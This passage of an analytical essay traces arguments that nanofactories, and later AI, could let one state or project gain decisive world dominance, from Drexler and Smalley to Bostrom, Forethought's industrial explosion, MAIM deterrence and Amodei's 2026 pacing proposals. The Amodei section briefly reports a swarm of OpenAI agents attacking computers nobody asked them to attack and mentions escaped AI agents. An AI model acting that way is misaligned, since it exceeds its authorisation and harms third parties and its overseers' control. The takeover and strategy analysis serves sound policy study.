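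A limited mandate might be a compromise. The consultants who designed the atomic authority in 1946 wanted it to control only what security required, and Bostrom wanted limits on assemblers to be temporary. Time limits matter because a small annual risk accumulates. If a world agency had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of becoming a tyranny, the risk would be about 2 per cent over twenty years but 63 per cent over a thousand.

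Governments often keep emergency powers much longer than they promised. Egypt declared a state of emergency after the assassination of President Sadat in 1981 and renewed it until 2012. An agency that controlled the world's nanofactories could also decide for itself whether the defences were ready and its work was finished.

### Whether citizens could resist

Freitas's essay *What Price Freedom?* discusses citizens' ability to resist their government. If people could resist successfully, their freedom would not depend entirely on good rulers or well-designed institutions. Orwell had made a similar point about cheap weapons in 1945.

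Citizens armed well enough to defeat a modern army could also kill a great many civilians. If just one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, each armed as well as everyone else. The case for arming citizens is therefore strongest for equipment that is useful mainly for defence. Shelters, air filters and devices that detect hidden cameras would make a population harder to control without making massacres much easier. So would encryption, which Bostrom thought might make some centralised singletons harder to form.

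In Caplan's history, foreign armies ended some totalitarian governments and officials inside the ruling party softened others, which suggests that armed citizens have not been the main threat to such governments. The ability of soldiers and officials to refuse orders may therefore matter more than the weapons ordinary people keep at home, at least until machines replace those soldiers and officials.

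### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom circulated an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, asking participants to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. The respondents had chosen to attend such a conference, so they were hardly a neutral sample, and most could not have been specialists in every danger listed.

For weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which nobody had yet built, the median guesses were 25 per cent for a disaster that killed at least a million people, 10 per cent for at least a billion, and 5 per cent for human extinction. For nuclear war, they were 30, 10 and 1 per cent. Superintelligent AI was the only other risk with a median of 5 per cent for extinction.

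The list did not include totalitarianism. The survey measured disasters by the number of people they killed, so a permanent world dictatorship that killed nobody would not have counted as a disaster.

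## 2000–2026: doubts about feasibility and the loss of interest in the nanotechnology scenario

Writing on the dangers of molecular manufacturing declined after about 2008, although nobody had shown that a government with nanofactories would be harmless. Public debate had moved to accidents and terrorists, prominent scientists had called the machines impossible, and research funding had gone to other work.

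People who dismissed the scenario often did not distinguish between the claims that nanofactories are impossible, that they are too far in the future to worry about, and that they would not give governments the power Drexler expected. The evidence that nanofactories are distant is much better than the evidence for either of the other claims.

### From governments to "extreme individuals"

Bill Joy's *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* probably did more than anything else to make the public worry about nanotechnology. He grouped it with genetic engineering and robotics because all three might produce destructive things that copy themselves. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) identified this self-replication as his main concern. Joy feared that the power to do great evil would spread beyond nation states, in "a surprising and terrible empowerment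 of extreme individuals".

Drexler had worried most about whoever built the first assembler, and he expected the builder to be a state. Joy was concerned with a later stage, when the knowledge has spread and almost anyone can use it. Both could be right, but people who learned about the subject from Joy would worry mainly about hackers and terrorists and would look to governments for protection.

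Some readers compared Joy's essay with Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, according to Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*. The comparison is awkward because Einstein's letter encouraged the American government to start its own atomic research. Joy preferred the example of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, though he complained that they had started about fifteen years too late.

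Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable, and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were a better answer than giving them up. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid doubted Joy's forecast itself. They recalled the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that families would soon heat their homes with uranium and drive cars powered by a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter. Langer admitted that nobody had worked any of this out, but thought that only details remained. Brown and Duguid saw the same jump in writing about nanotechnology, where computer simulations suggested that the machines could work in theory but nobody had laid out a detailed route to a practical system.

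Brown and Duguid also argued that society can slow a technology down, as when protesters, regulators and shoppers forced companies such as Monsanto to retreat on genetically modified crops within a few years. This example is less reassuring about governments, because shoppers cannot boycott a secret weapons laboratory. Brown and Duguid noted that most people learned of the atomic bomb only when it exploded. Their warning about overreaction is more relevant to tyranny. They thought that people who exaggerated the threat might come to see civil liberties as "an expendable luxury".

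### Gray goo and the reply of 2004

Newspapers and novelists took up gray goo more than anything else in Joy's essay. In Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002), a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a laboratory in the Nevada desert. Freitas listed two more nanotechnology thrillers from the next two years. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about gray goo, though he later wrote that he had never used the phrase.

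Chris Phoenix and Drexler answered in June 2004 with the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that manufacturers did not need free-moving replicators. The lathes and drills in an ordinary machine shop, for example, can make the parts for more lathes and drills, but they cannot move around and reproduce on their own. Building a runaway replicator would require a great deal of difficult extra engineering that would be of no use to a manufacturer.

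A factory that sits on a bench is a good answer to the fear of an accident, but it does nothing to reduce the danger from states. A military would prefer such a factory to a swarm that feeds on living things, because the swarm might consume life in its own country, while the factory can be switched off once it has made enough missiles.

Drexler made the same distinction in his article that month. He wished he had described molecular manufacturing from the start as a bulky desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet, so that people would think about its owners. The press had trouble with the distinction. He complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported him as saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, as warning about powerful weapons.

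Some scientists also misread the paper. In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering wrote in a report on nanotechnology that Drexler had "retracted his position" on gray goo. In the same passage, the academies dismissed fears of uncontrolled replication as science fiction and wrote that they had seen no evidence that machines able to build things atom by atom were possible. A reader could easily have concluded that the nanofactory had been discredited too. But GiveWell noted that these pages seem to be about Drexler's older idea of free-moving assemblers, so it is unclear how far the criticism applies to a nanofactory.

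### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known scientific critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he gave two reasons why an assembler could not work.

Smalley called the first problem "fat fingers". When two molecules react, several neighbouring atoms shift at the same time, and he thought an assembler would need a finger to control each of them. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. He called the second problem "sticky fingers". An atom that binds to a finger firmly enough to be carried may not come off at its destination.

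In a 2003 open letter on the Foresight Institute's website, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without them. His assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule in the right place, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. Smalley's misunderstanding was partly understandable, since *Engines of Creation* describes assemblers that add atoms to a workpiece "a few at a time". Drexler later called "atom by atom" an inaccurate popular version of his idea.

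The letter opened a four-part exchange between Drexler and Smalley in *Chemical & Engineering News* that December. Smalley asked what would replace the fingers. He argued that something like an enzyme would need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that a machine can position molecules without liquid. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does not make them react the way you want, and accused Drexler of frightening children.

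Smalley's later argument is much better than the one about fingers. A factory would need many different reactions that each work almost every time in a vacuum, and Drexler could not point to experiments that showed this. But the claim about fingers was already doubtful as a general law, because a tool can let go of its load if the load binds more strongly to the workpiece. In 1999, two researchers at Cornell University had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up single molecules of carbon monoxide and bond them to single iron atoms. The Ottawa experiments of 2026 went further, because each molecule left a pair of carbon atoms at a chosen spot.

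The New Atlantis (2004) took Drexler's side and observed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him in the dozen years since he set out his ideas rigorously. That doesn't show the machines would work, since a design can contain no known mistake and still fail. None of the people GiveWell interviewed a decade later thought the exchange had settled the question.

### Where the research money went

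The chemistry mattered so much to both men partly because the American government had begun to spend heavily on nanotechnology. Smalley believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for the research. The Foresight Institute announced the exchange as *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge* (2003) and said that Smalley had failed to defend national policy.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative favoured materials and devices from the beginning. It defined nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres, which covers better catalysts, coatings and computer chips, none of which requires an assembler. When President Clinton announced the programme, his examples were very strong materials, a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold a library's worth of data, and the detection of tumours only a few cells across.

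According to The New Atlantis, some lawmakers who talked about nanotechnology's industrial potential seem to have had Drexler's factories in mind rather than products such as stain-free trousers. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix recalled that leaders of the national programme and of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, opposed molecular manufacturing because they worried that its perceived risks would lead policymakers to cut funding for the whole field. Scientists who worked on molecular manufacturing had started to run into career trouble in the mid-1990s.

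Phoenix was on the losing side, so his account may be a little unfair. Funding agencies generally prefer experiments that can produce results within a few years, and Drexler had mostly offered calculations. They might have turned him down even without the fear of gray goo, but the fear made it easier, because a scientist who called the machines impossible could both reassure the public and defend his budget.

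The resulting funding was lopsided. The American budget for 2015 gave the programme more than 1.5 billion dollars, while Phoenix guessed that the whole world was spending about a million dollars a year on molecular manufacturing, excluding any secret projects.

### The review of 2006

The 2003 law that authorised the nanotechnology spending also called for a regular expert review. An early version of the bill would have included a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law called for one on "molecular self-assembly" instead, which usually means letting molecules come together by themselves. The National Research Council's committee still devoted four pages of its 2006 report to the kind of manufacturing Drexler had proposed.

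The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, as GiveWell later noted, but it declined to rely on them. It concluded that nobody could yet predict which reactions such a system could perform, or its error rate, speed and energy efficiency. It compared Drexler's work with that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who worked out in 1903 how rockets might explore space, and with recent studies of elevators into orbit. Tsiolkovsky turned out to be right, but the first satellite was launched 54 years later, and nobody has built a space elevator. The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

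This left the feasibility of nanofactories open, but few people discussed what it meant for the political argument. How dangerous a nanofactory would be depends on the quantities the committee could not predict. If a one-kilogram factory took a year to copy itself, growing to a million tonnes of factories would take thirty years instead of three and a half days, and every rival would have time to build its own. A nanofactory that was slow and hard to run would show that Drexler was right about the chemistry but would give no government a decisive lead.

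### How far away it is

GiveWell's staff reviewed the subject in 2015 and talked to five specialists, including Drexler and Phoenix. Most found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle, but they disagreed about what it could make and how soon. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, doubted that engineers could get from soft, protein-like machines to the stiff, dry ones in Drexler's designs. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous version might be possible within a decade if people agreed on a route and invested heavily. The other three thought it was further away.

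A decade has now passed without a nanofactory. Drexler and Phoenix's forecast depended heavily on an investment that nobody made, so this does not refute them. The specialists also thought that a close observer of the field would almost certainly see dangerous progress coming, unless a government worked in secret. Phoenix thought a secret project might succeed in as few as ten years, and that outsiders might not notice it because it could hire competent chemists and physicists who were not famous enough to be missed.

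Ben Snodin, who researched the question from about 2020 to 2022, estimated the chances of any technology with roughly the powers of a nanofactory, including one that worked differently from Drexler's designs. He gave it a 20 to 70 per cent chance of being possible. If it was possible, his median guess for its arrival was 2110. 80,000 Hours repeats his estimate of a 4 to 5 per cent chance that it arrives by 2040, along with his warning that the guess is unstable.

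Snodin gave such late dates mainly because progress had been slow. He guessed that researchers had come about a tenth of the way in 35 years. At that speed the rest would take more than three centuries, so reaching the goal even by 2110 would require work to go several times faster. He also thought the first few steps would bring little commercial reward, so companies had little reason to take them.

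Most of his estimate for 2040 depended on AI that transforms the economy. He put the chance of such AI by then at 16 per cent, the chance that the manufacturing technology is possible at 50 per cent, and the chance that the AI would deliver it in time at 40 per cent. The product is about 3 per cent. Without such AI, he allowed only 1 or 2 per cent. A reader who thinks transformative AI by 2040 is 60 per cent likely, and keeps his other numbers, would get about 12 per cent.

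So far AI has helped mostly with design. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for software that predicts the shapes of proteins, and to David Baker for designing new proteins. In 2022 Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported making protein rings that fit around protein axles, though nothing drove the rings to turn in a chosen direction. In 2025 it reported AI-designed enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps. This work is progress on the route Drexler now prefers, which starts with biological molecules in water. But living cells still have to make the proteins, and a designed enzyme does one job, while an assembler would have to take new instructions.

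AI can also help people handle single atoms. In 2022 researchers at Aalto University in Finland described software that had learned by trial and error to move silver atoms across a surface with a microscope. Reliability is still the obstacle. To have an even chance of placing a million atoms without a mistake, as many as Drexler's 1986 assembler contained, a machine could fail only about once in 1.4 million placements. The carbon placements in Ottawa failed about once in fifteen, and even the same company's unbroken run of successful removals is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. A factory could test its parts and throw away the bad ones, so it would not need perfection, but it would still have to be thousands of times more reliable than anything in a laboratory today, and enormously faster.

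### Whether the danger was misdescribed

In 2014 Phoenix still thought that a country with a large enough lead might gain a decisive advantage, and that a rival might attack its industry or impose intrusive surveillance to prevent this. In 2003 he and Treder had wanted a closely guarded international programme, but he now thought it safer for hobbyists and academics to develop the technology in public, a little at a time. Without a military sponsor, progress would be slower and easier to follow, and no country would be likely to get far ahead.

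That would make a sudden conquest less likely, but it would also give more people the tools. Phoenix wanted hobbyists to have the technology, which is hard to reconcile with his belief that attacking with nanofactory-built weapons would be much easier than defending against them. He suggested that experts should first check whether it was too dangerous even for that. He also took comfort from petrol, which has not become a major weapon, although a fuel that burns so well and that anyone can buy might have sounded terrifying in advance.

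Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, argued that fears of an arms race may be overstated. They tried to weigh nanotechnology's effects on wealth, the environment, war, surveillance, AI and space travel, without quantifying them. They tentatively concluded that it would do more good than harm, mostly because cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might largely solve climate change.

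They pointed out that only ten of about two hundred countries had ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those had entered an unlimited arms race. They also thought that governments increasingly wanted small, precise weapons, and that the nuclear powers might feel able to give up their warheads if nanofactories made such weapons cheap. They worried more about terrorists and rogue states than about war.

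The record of nuclear restraint is limited evidence that states would show restraint with a nanofactory's weapons, because nuclear bombs are expensive and difficult to make, and a nanofactory's weapons might be neither. Precise weapons could also restore the pressure to fire first, since weapons accurate and numerous enough to replace nuclear missiles may also be able to destroy a rival's missiles in their silos.

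Umbrello and Baum thought the worst result of cheap surveillance would be the kind of oppressive world government that Caplan had feared. But they noted that citizens can use cheap cameras too, as they already do to film violent police, and they could not decide which effect would be larger. Such footage restrains the police only if a judge, a voter or a senior officer is willing to act on it.

Umbrello and Baum assessed weapons, surveillance and AI separately, and acknowledged that adding up the results left out connections between the three. Drexler's argument depends on those connections, because neither cheap drones nor cameras alone would let a government control a city. He feared a government that had enormous numbers of drones and cameras, and machines clever enough to run them. Umbrello and Baum did not assess that combination.

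## 2014–2026: the argument about world domination moves to AI

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described AI as the main route to world domination. Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources big enough for "complete world domination". Nanofactories still appear in the book, but as something a superintelligent machine might invent after it had already overtaken everyone.

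Much of Drexler's reasoning also applies to AI. A government would again have a general-purpose technology that could copy itself, help to improve itself and do the work of people who might refuse orders. Copying would be faster, because a computer can copy a program in minutes, while a nanofactory would have to build each copy from atoms. But each running copy needs computing power, and the best AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones. Inspectors could therefore track the chips, as the atomic planners of 1946 hoped to track uranium, whereas a nanofactory's raw materials would be too common to track.

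Drexler expected a government to control the first assemblers, but private companies have built the leading AI systems and sell access to them around the world. Bostrom thought governments would try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a breakthrough, and might steal or destroy one abroad.

### Bostrom's table of technology races

Whether one project gets far ahead of the others depends on how its lead compares with the time a machine takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, Bostrom argued, the first project will probably finish it before the second one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time. To gauge typical leads, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered important.

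| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
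| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The dates for the fusion bomb do not fit a 36-month gap. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 but did not test a two-stage bomb like the American one until November 1955. Bostrom seems to have counted to the later test.

None of these leads resulted in world domination, including the two that lasted four years or more. Bostrom thought the United States might have been able to turn its atomic monopoly into a decisive advantage, although American officers doubted in 1949 that their bombs would make the Soviet Union surrender. The table shows that rivals are often months or years apart, but it can't show how much power a lead gives, which depends on what the leader can do before the other side catches up.

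Bostrom thought a short lead in AI could matter a great deal because progress might speed up near the end. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. When the leader finishes, a rival six months behind is still three months away from AI that does most of the work of improving itself.

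He illustrated the acceleration with a simple model. People's work doubles a machine's ability every 18 months until the machine contributes as much to its own improvement as they do. If its contribution then grows with its ability, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the machine is a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months. The model assumes that improvements get easier to make as the machine gets better. In many fields, though, researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more effort.

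The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with Bostrom in a guest section of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better tools still does less research than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. He added in the comments that even this would give it only a modest fraction of the world's output. He also thought a firm that did become dominant was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing other people's.

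Christiano's objection applies best to a small company that appears suddenly, and less well to a government that already has a quarter of the world economy. It also matters less if technology advances very quickly. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could pull ahead without any sudden jump. If AI steadily doubled the productivity of a country's factories every month, they would be 4,096 times as productive as those of a rival one year behind.

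In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to many more readers with *Situational Awareness*. In the section "The free world must prevail", he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that democracies had to stay ahead of China. That November, a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

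*Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for an AI arms race rests on several claims that people tend to accept together. The most basic is that some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive advantage. The case also requires that the leading country stay ahead, keep control of its own AI, and finish before anyone attacks it.

### Robots first, nanofactories last

An AI on a computer cannot build drones or dig shelters by itself. Researchers at Forethought, a small research organisation in Oxford, have tried to work out how quickly it could gain physical power. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this process an "industrial explosion". *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast conversation with Davidson, divides it into three stages.

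In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A novice electrician might wear a headset and follow instructions from a system that knows as much as the best electrician alive. The gain depends partly on how much better the best workers are than ordinary ones. In the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (2025), one reader passed on David Manheim's objection that the piece relied too much on a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than average, bringing everyone up to their standard would raise output much further.

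In the second stage, robots take over the manual work and build factories that make more robots. A physicist interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* estimated the speed of this growth from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others and therefore show how much steel, machinery and electricity it takes to make more of each. He found that such an economy could double about once a year if labour were free, even with heavy regulation. At that rate, a million robots would become a billion in ten years. He did not think scarce raw materials would be a hard barrier.

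The last stage is atomically precise manufacturing, the technology Drexler described in 1986. By then AI systems would be doing the research, and Davidson thinks the economy might eventually double every week, which would turn a million machines into a billion in ten weeks. Davidson and Hadshar used the fastest-breeding organisms as a guide to the maximum speed. A commenter asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, since nobody assumes that a robot can't outrun a cheetah. But the comparison with organisms could also overestimate the maximum speed, because a bacterium copies itself in warm broth with its food already dissolved, while a factory has to mine and refine its materials.

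The argument for domination therefore no longer depends on nanofactories, but their speed still matters a lot. If two countries have equally good machines and one starts three months earlier, its lead is only 19 per cent with robots that double in number every year, but more than 8,000 to 1 with machines that double every week, at least until heat, energy or materials slow the growth.

Robots would also build on an existing economy. Drexler's leader would have had the world's only assembler, but every industrial country already has factories, mines and power stations that AI could direct. China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Forethought's podcast discusses whether authoritarian governments might lose the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) but still win the race to expand industry. A government that can clear land and approve a thousand factories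 by decree might double its industry faster than one that must hold hearings first.

### When a lead grows by itself

Davidson then asked whether a country could dominate the others by growing faster, without attacking them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he called his conclusions speculative and set aside the possibility that other countries would use force.

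If two economies both grow at 3 per cent a year, the one that starts twice as big stays twice as big. The ratio between them increases if growth rates rise with size. Davidson expected this to happen after AGI because a country could spend its output on more machine workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more workers. He acknowledged that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

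The simplest equation of this kind is

dX/dt = X²

where X is the size of the economy and t is time. Doubling X makes the economy add four times as much output per unit of time, so its percentage growth rate doubles too. An economy that starts at size X₀ has the size

X(t) = X₀ / (1 − X₀t)

With starting sizes of 2 and 1, the lead grows like this:

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
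|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 to 1 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 to 1 |

By the end, the smaller economy has nearly doubled and its growth is speeding up too, but it has gone through much less of its acceleration than the larger one. The equation has to fail before t = 0.5, when the larger economy would be infinitely big. The result depends on how much of the acceleration happens before the equation fails.

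Trade alone could reverse the result. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries producing the other three quarters trade freely, they behave more like a single economy three times the size of the US economy. By the same equation, with starting sizes of 3 and 1, their combined economy would be 21 times as big as the US economy at t = 0.3. Davidson concluded that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world.

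The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thought the United States might do so alone if it led in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the industrial revolution. A similar rise would give America about 70 per cent, if it applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's and takes it from 1:3 to 8:3. But Britain started from a very small share and never came close to half, and Germany and the United States adopted its machines and overtook it.

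A country that stopped trading would also lack important inputs. No country can make advanced chips alone, and without the Dutch company ASML, the United States would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson supposed that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. That would be a disaster in today's economy, but if output doubled every year, the leader would recover in about nineteen months, and if it doubled every week, in about eleven days. He thought it more plausible that the leader would withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten a break to get trade terms that kept it ahead.

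He was most worried about copying. Instead of making its own discoveries, a follower can read about the leader's, steal them or take apart a finished product. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training methods. Customers abroad can also train their own AI on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. Companies in the leading country would compete to sell their technology abroad, and the government would have to stop them even though the sales made the country richer.

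Many of the new machines might not be in the leading country. Germany already has factories and workers, so those workers might use instructions from American AI to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. Davidson therefore thought the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He could imagine democracies making that effort against authoritarian states, or a small group doing so after a coup.

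A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected much less copying, because once AI systems did all the research, no human employee would know the secrets and rivals could not plant a human spy. Bostrom had made a similar point about AI systems having no disgruntled employees. In 2026, however, the leading companies still employ thousands of people. The reader thought even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo, which is a big exception.

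Members of a winning bloc might also worry about each other, because if 51 of 100 equal traders leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thought a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

Even a very large lead could be temporary, because the leader would stop pulling ahead once it reached the limits of what technology can do, and others could then catch up. Davidson answered that the leader might use its advantage to claim resources first, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that controlled most of the rest of that energy would stay ahead even after everyone had the same machines.

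Davidson also considered a single company. If it started with $1 trillion of machines that doubled every month, it would pass the world's roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in nine months. If the machines doubled every year, it would need almost nine years, which would give a government plenty of time to step in. Davidson thought a company could conceivably do it but probably would not.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

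A country that expected to fall permanently behind in AI might act before that happened. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed basing deterrence on this possibility. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI company Scale AI.

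The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that rivals have a reason to stop any state from building superintelligence, because the state could threaten them if it kept control of it and would endanger everyone if it lost control. The rivals could start with cyberattacks on data centres. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that they might go on to bomb the data centres or the power supply. If the threat of attack is convincing enough, the rivals do not have to carry it out.

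Nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger than MAIM. A government retaliates after missiles have landed or while they are on the way, but under MAIM it would have to act against research. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express column on treaty verification, notes that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Spies inside the company might know the difference. Without them, a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

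Sabotage may also only delay the work. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme. Once trained, an AI may be easier to hide than a reactor, because its owner can keep copies of the software elsewhere. A leader whose AI is far ahead may be able to block cyberattacks that would have worked a few months earlier. So the saboteur has to act after the danger is clear but before the defences are too good, and that period may be very short or not exist.

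Iraq had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, but the United States and China both have them. If China bombed an American data centre, the United States could bomb a Chinese one, and neither government could be sure where the exchange would stop. Threatening to bomb data centres deters only if the attacker seems willing to run that risk and the victim seems likely to give way.

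Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered their critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They thought the right stabilising measures could make the urge to sabotage less dangerous. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the threat of sabotage, but it is weaker evidence that the threat would keep the peace, since Gubrud had used the same fear of a rival pulling ahead to explain why a war might start.

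Some measures would help even if deterrence is unreliable. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggested putting data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments could also tell each other beforehand which projects they would consider intolerable. If they agreed on a list of such projects, they would be close to an agreement to limit them.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

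In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make the systems safer.

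He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen in order. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law prevented such agreements. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

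Amodei wanted to keep the American lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft of AI models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Davidson thought a bloc would need roughly these controls to outgrow everyone else. Amodei wanted them so that democracies could slow down safely, but Chinese officials have to plan for what an American government could do with the lead.

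The New Indian Express columnist saw a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The columnist drew on a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the stakes, the model predicts that both countries pause, both race, both would prefer to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the country behind sprints. The columnist thought Amodei was writing about the last case. In the model, the rival stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips does not have that effect.

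That finding depends on how the model treats chips. Suppose the country behind has a 30 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which it would lose 20. Sprinting is worth 3 minus 2, so it sprints. If it comes to believe it would lose 40 in the disaster, sprinting is worth 3 minus 4, and it stops. It also stops if a chip shortage cuts its chance of winning to 15 per cent, because sprinting is then worth 1.5 minus 2. In this simpler case, changing the country's beliefs about the disaster and restricting its chips both work, but only the first gives the two governments something to agree about.

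Verification is a harder problem. Amodei suggested four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. As a precedent for a speed limit on AI that improves itself, he cited the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles. As the column noted in reply, satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot measure an AI's rate of self-improvement. Evaluators inside the laboratories might be able to, but for an agreement with China, each country would have to let the other's experts, or inspectors both trusted, into its most secret projects. The consultants of 1946 had given up on that kind of inspection.

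The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but the US and Chinese governments did not. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Even so, the two governments agreed later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If escaped American AI agents attacked Chinese computers, Washington could use the channel to say that the attack was an accident, which might keep China from retaliating by mistake. The agreement does not limit what either country can build.

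In November, Amodei welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and called for American legislation with "speed limits" to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement. He still wanted coordination with China alongside export controls, and thought a complete stop was neither possible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### How far ahead the United States is

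All of these plans depend on the size of the lead. If the United States is years ahead, it can slow down for a year and keep its lead, but China has more reason to fear what comes next. If the United States is only a few months ahead, it could lose its lead by pausing for a year.

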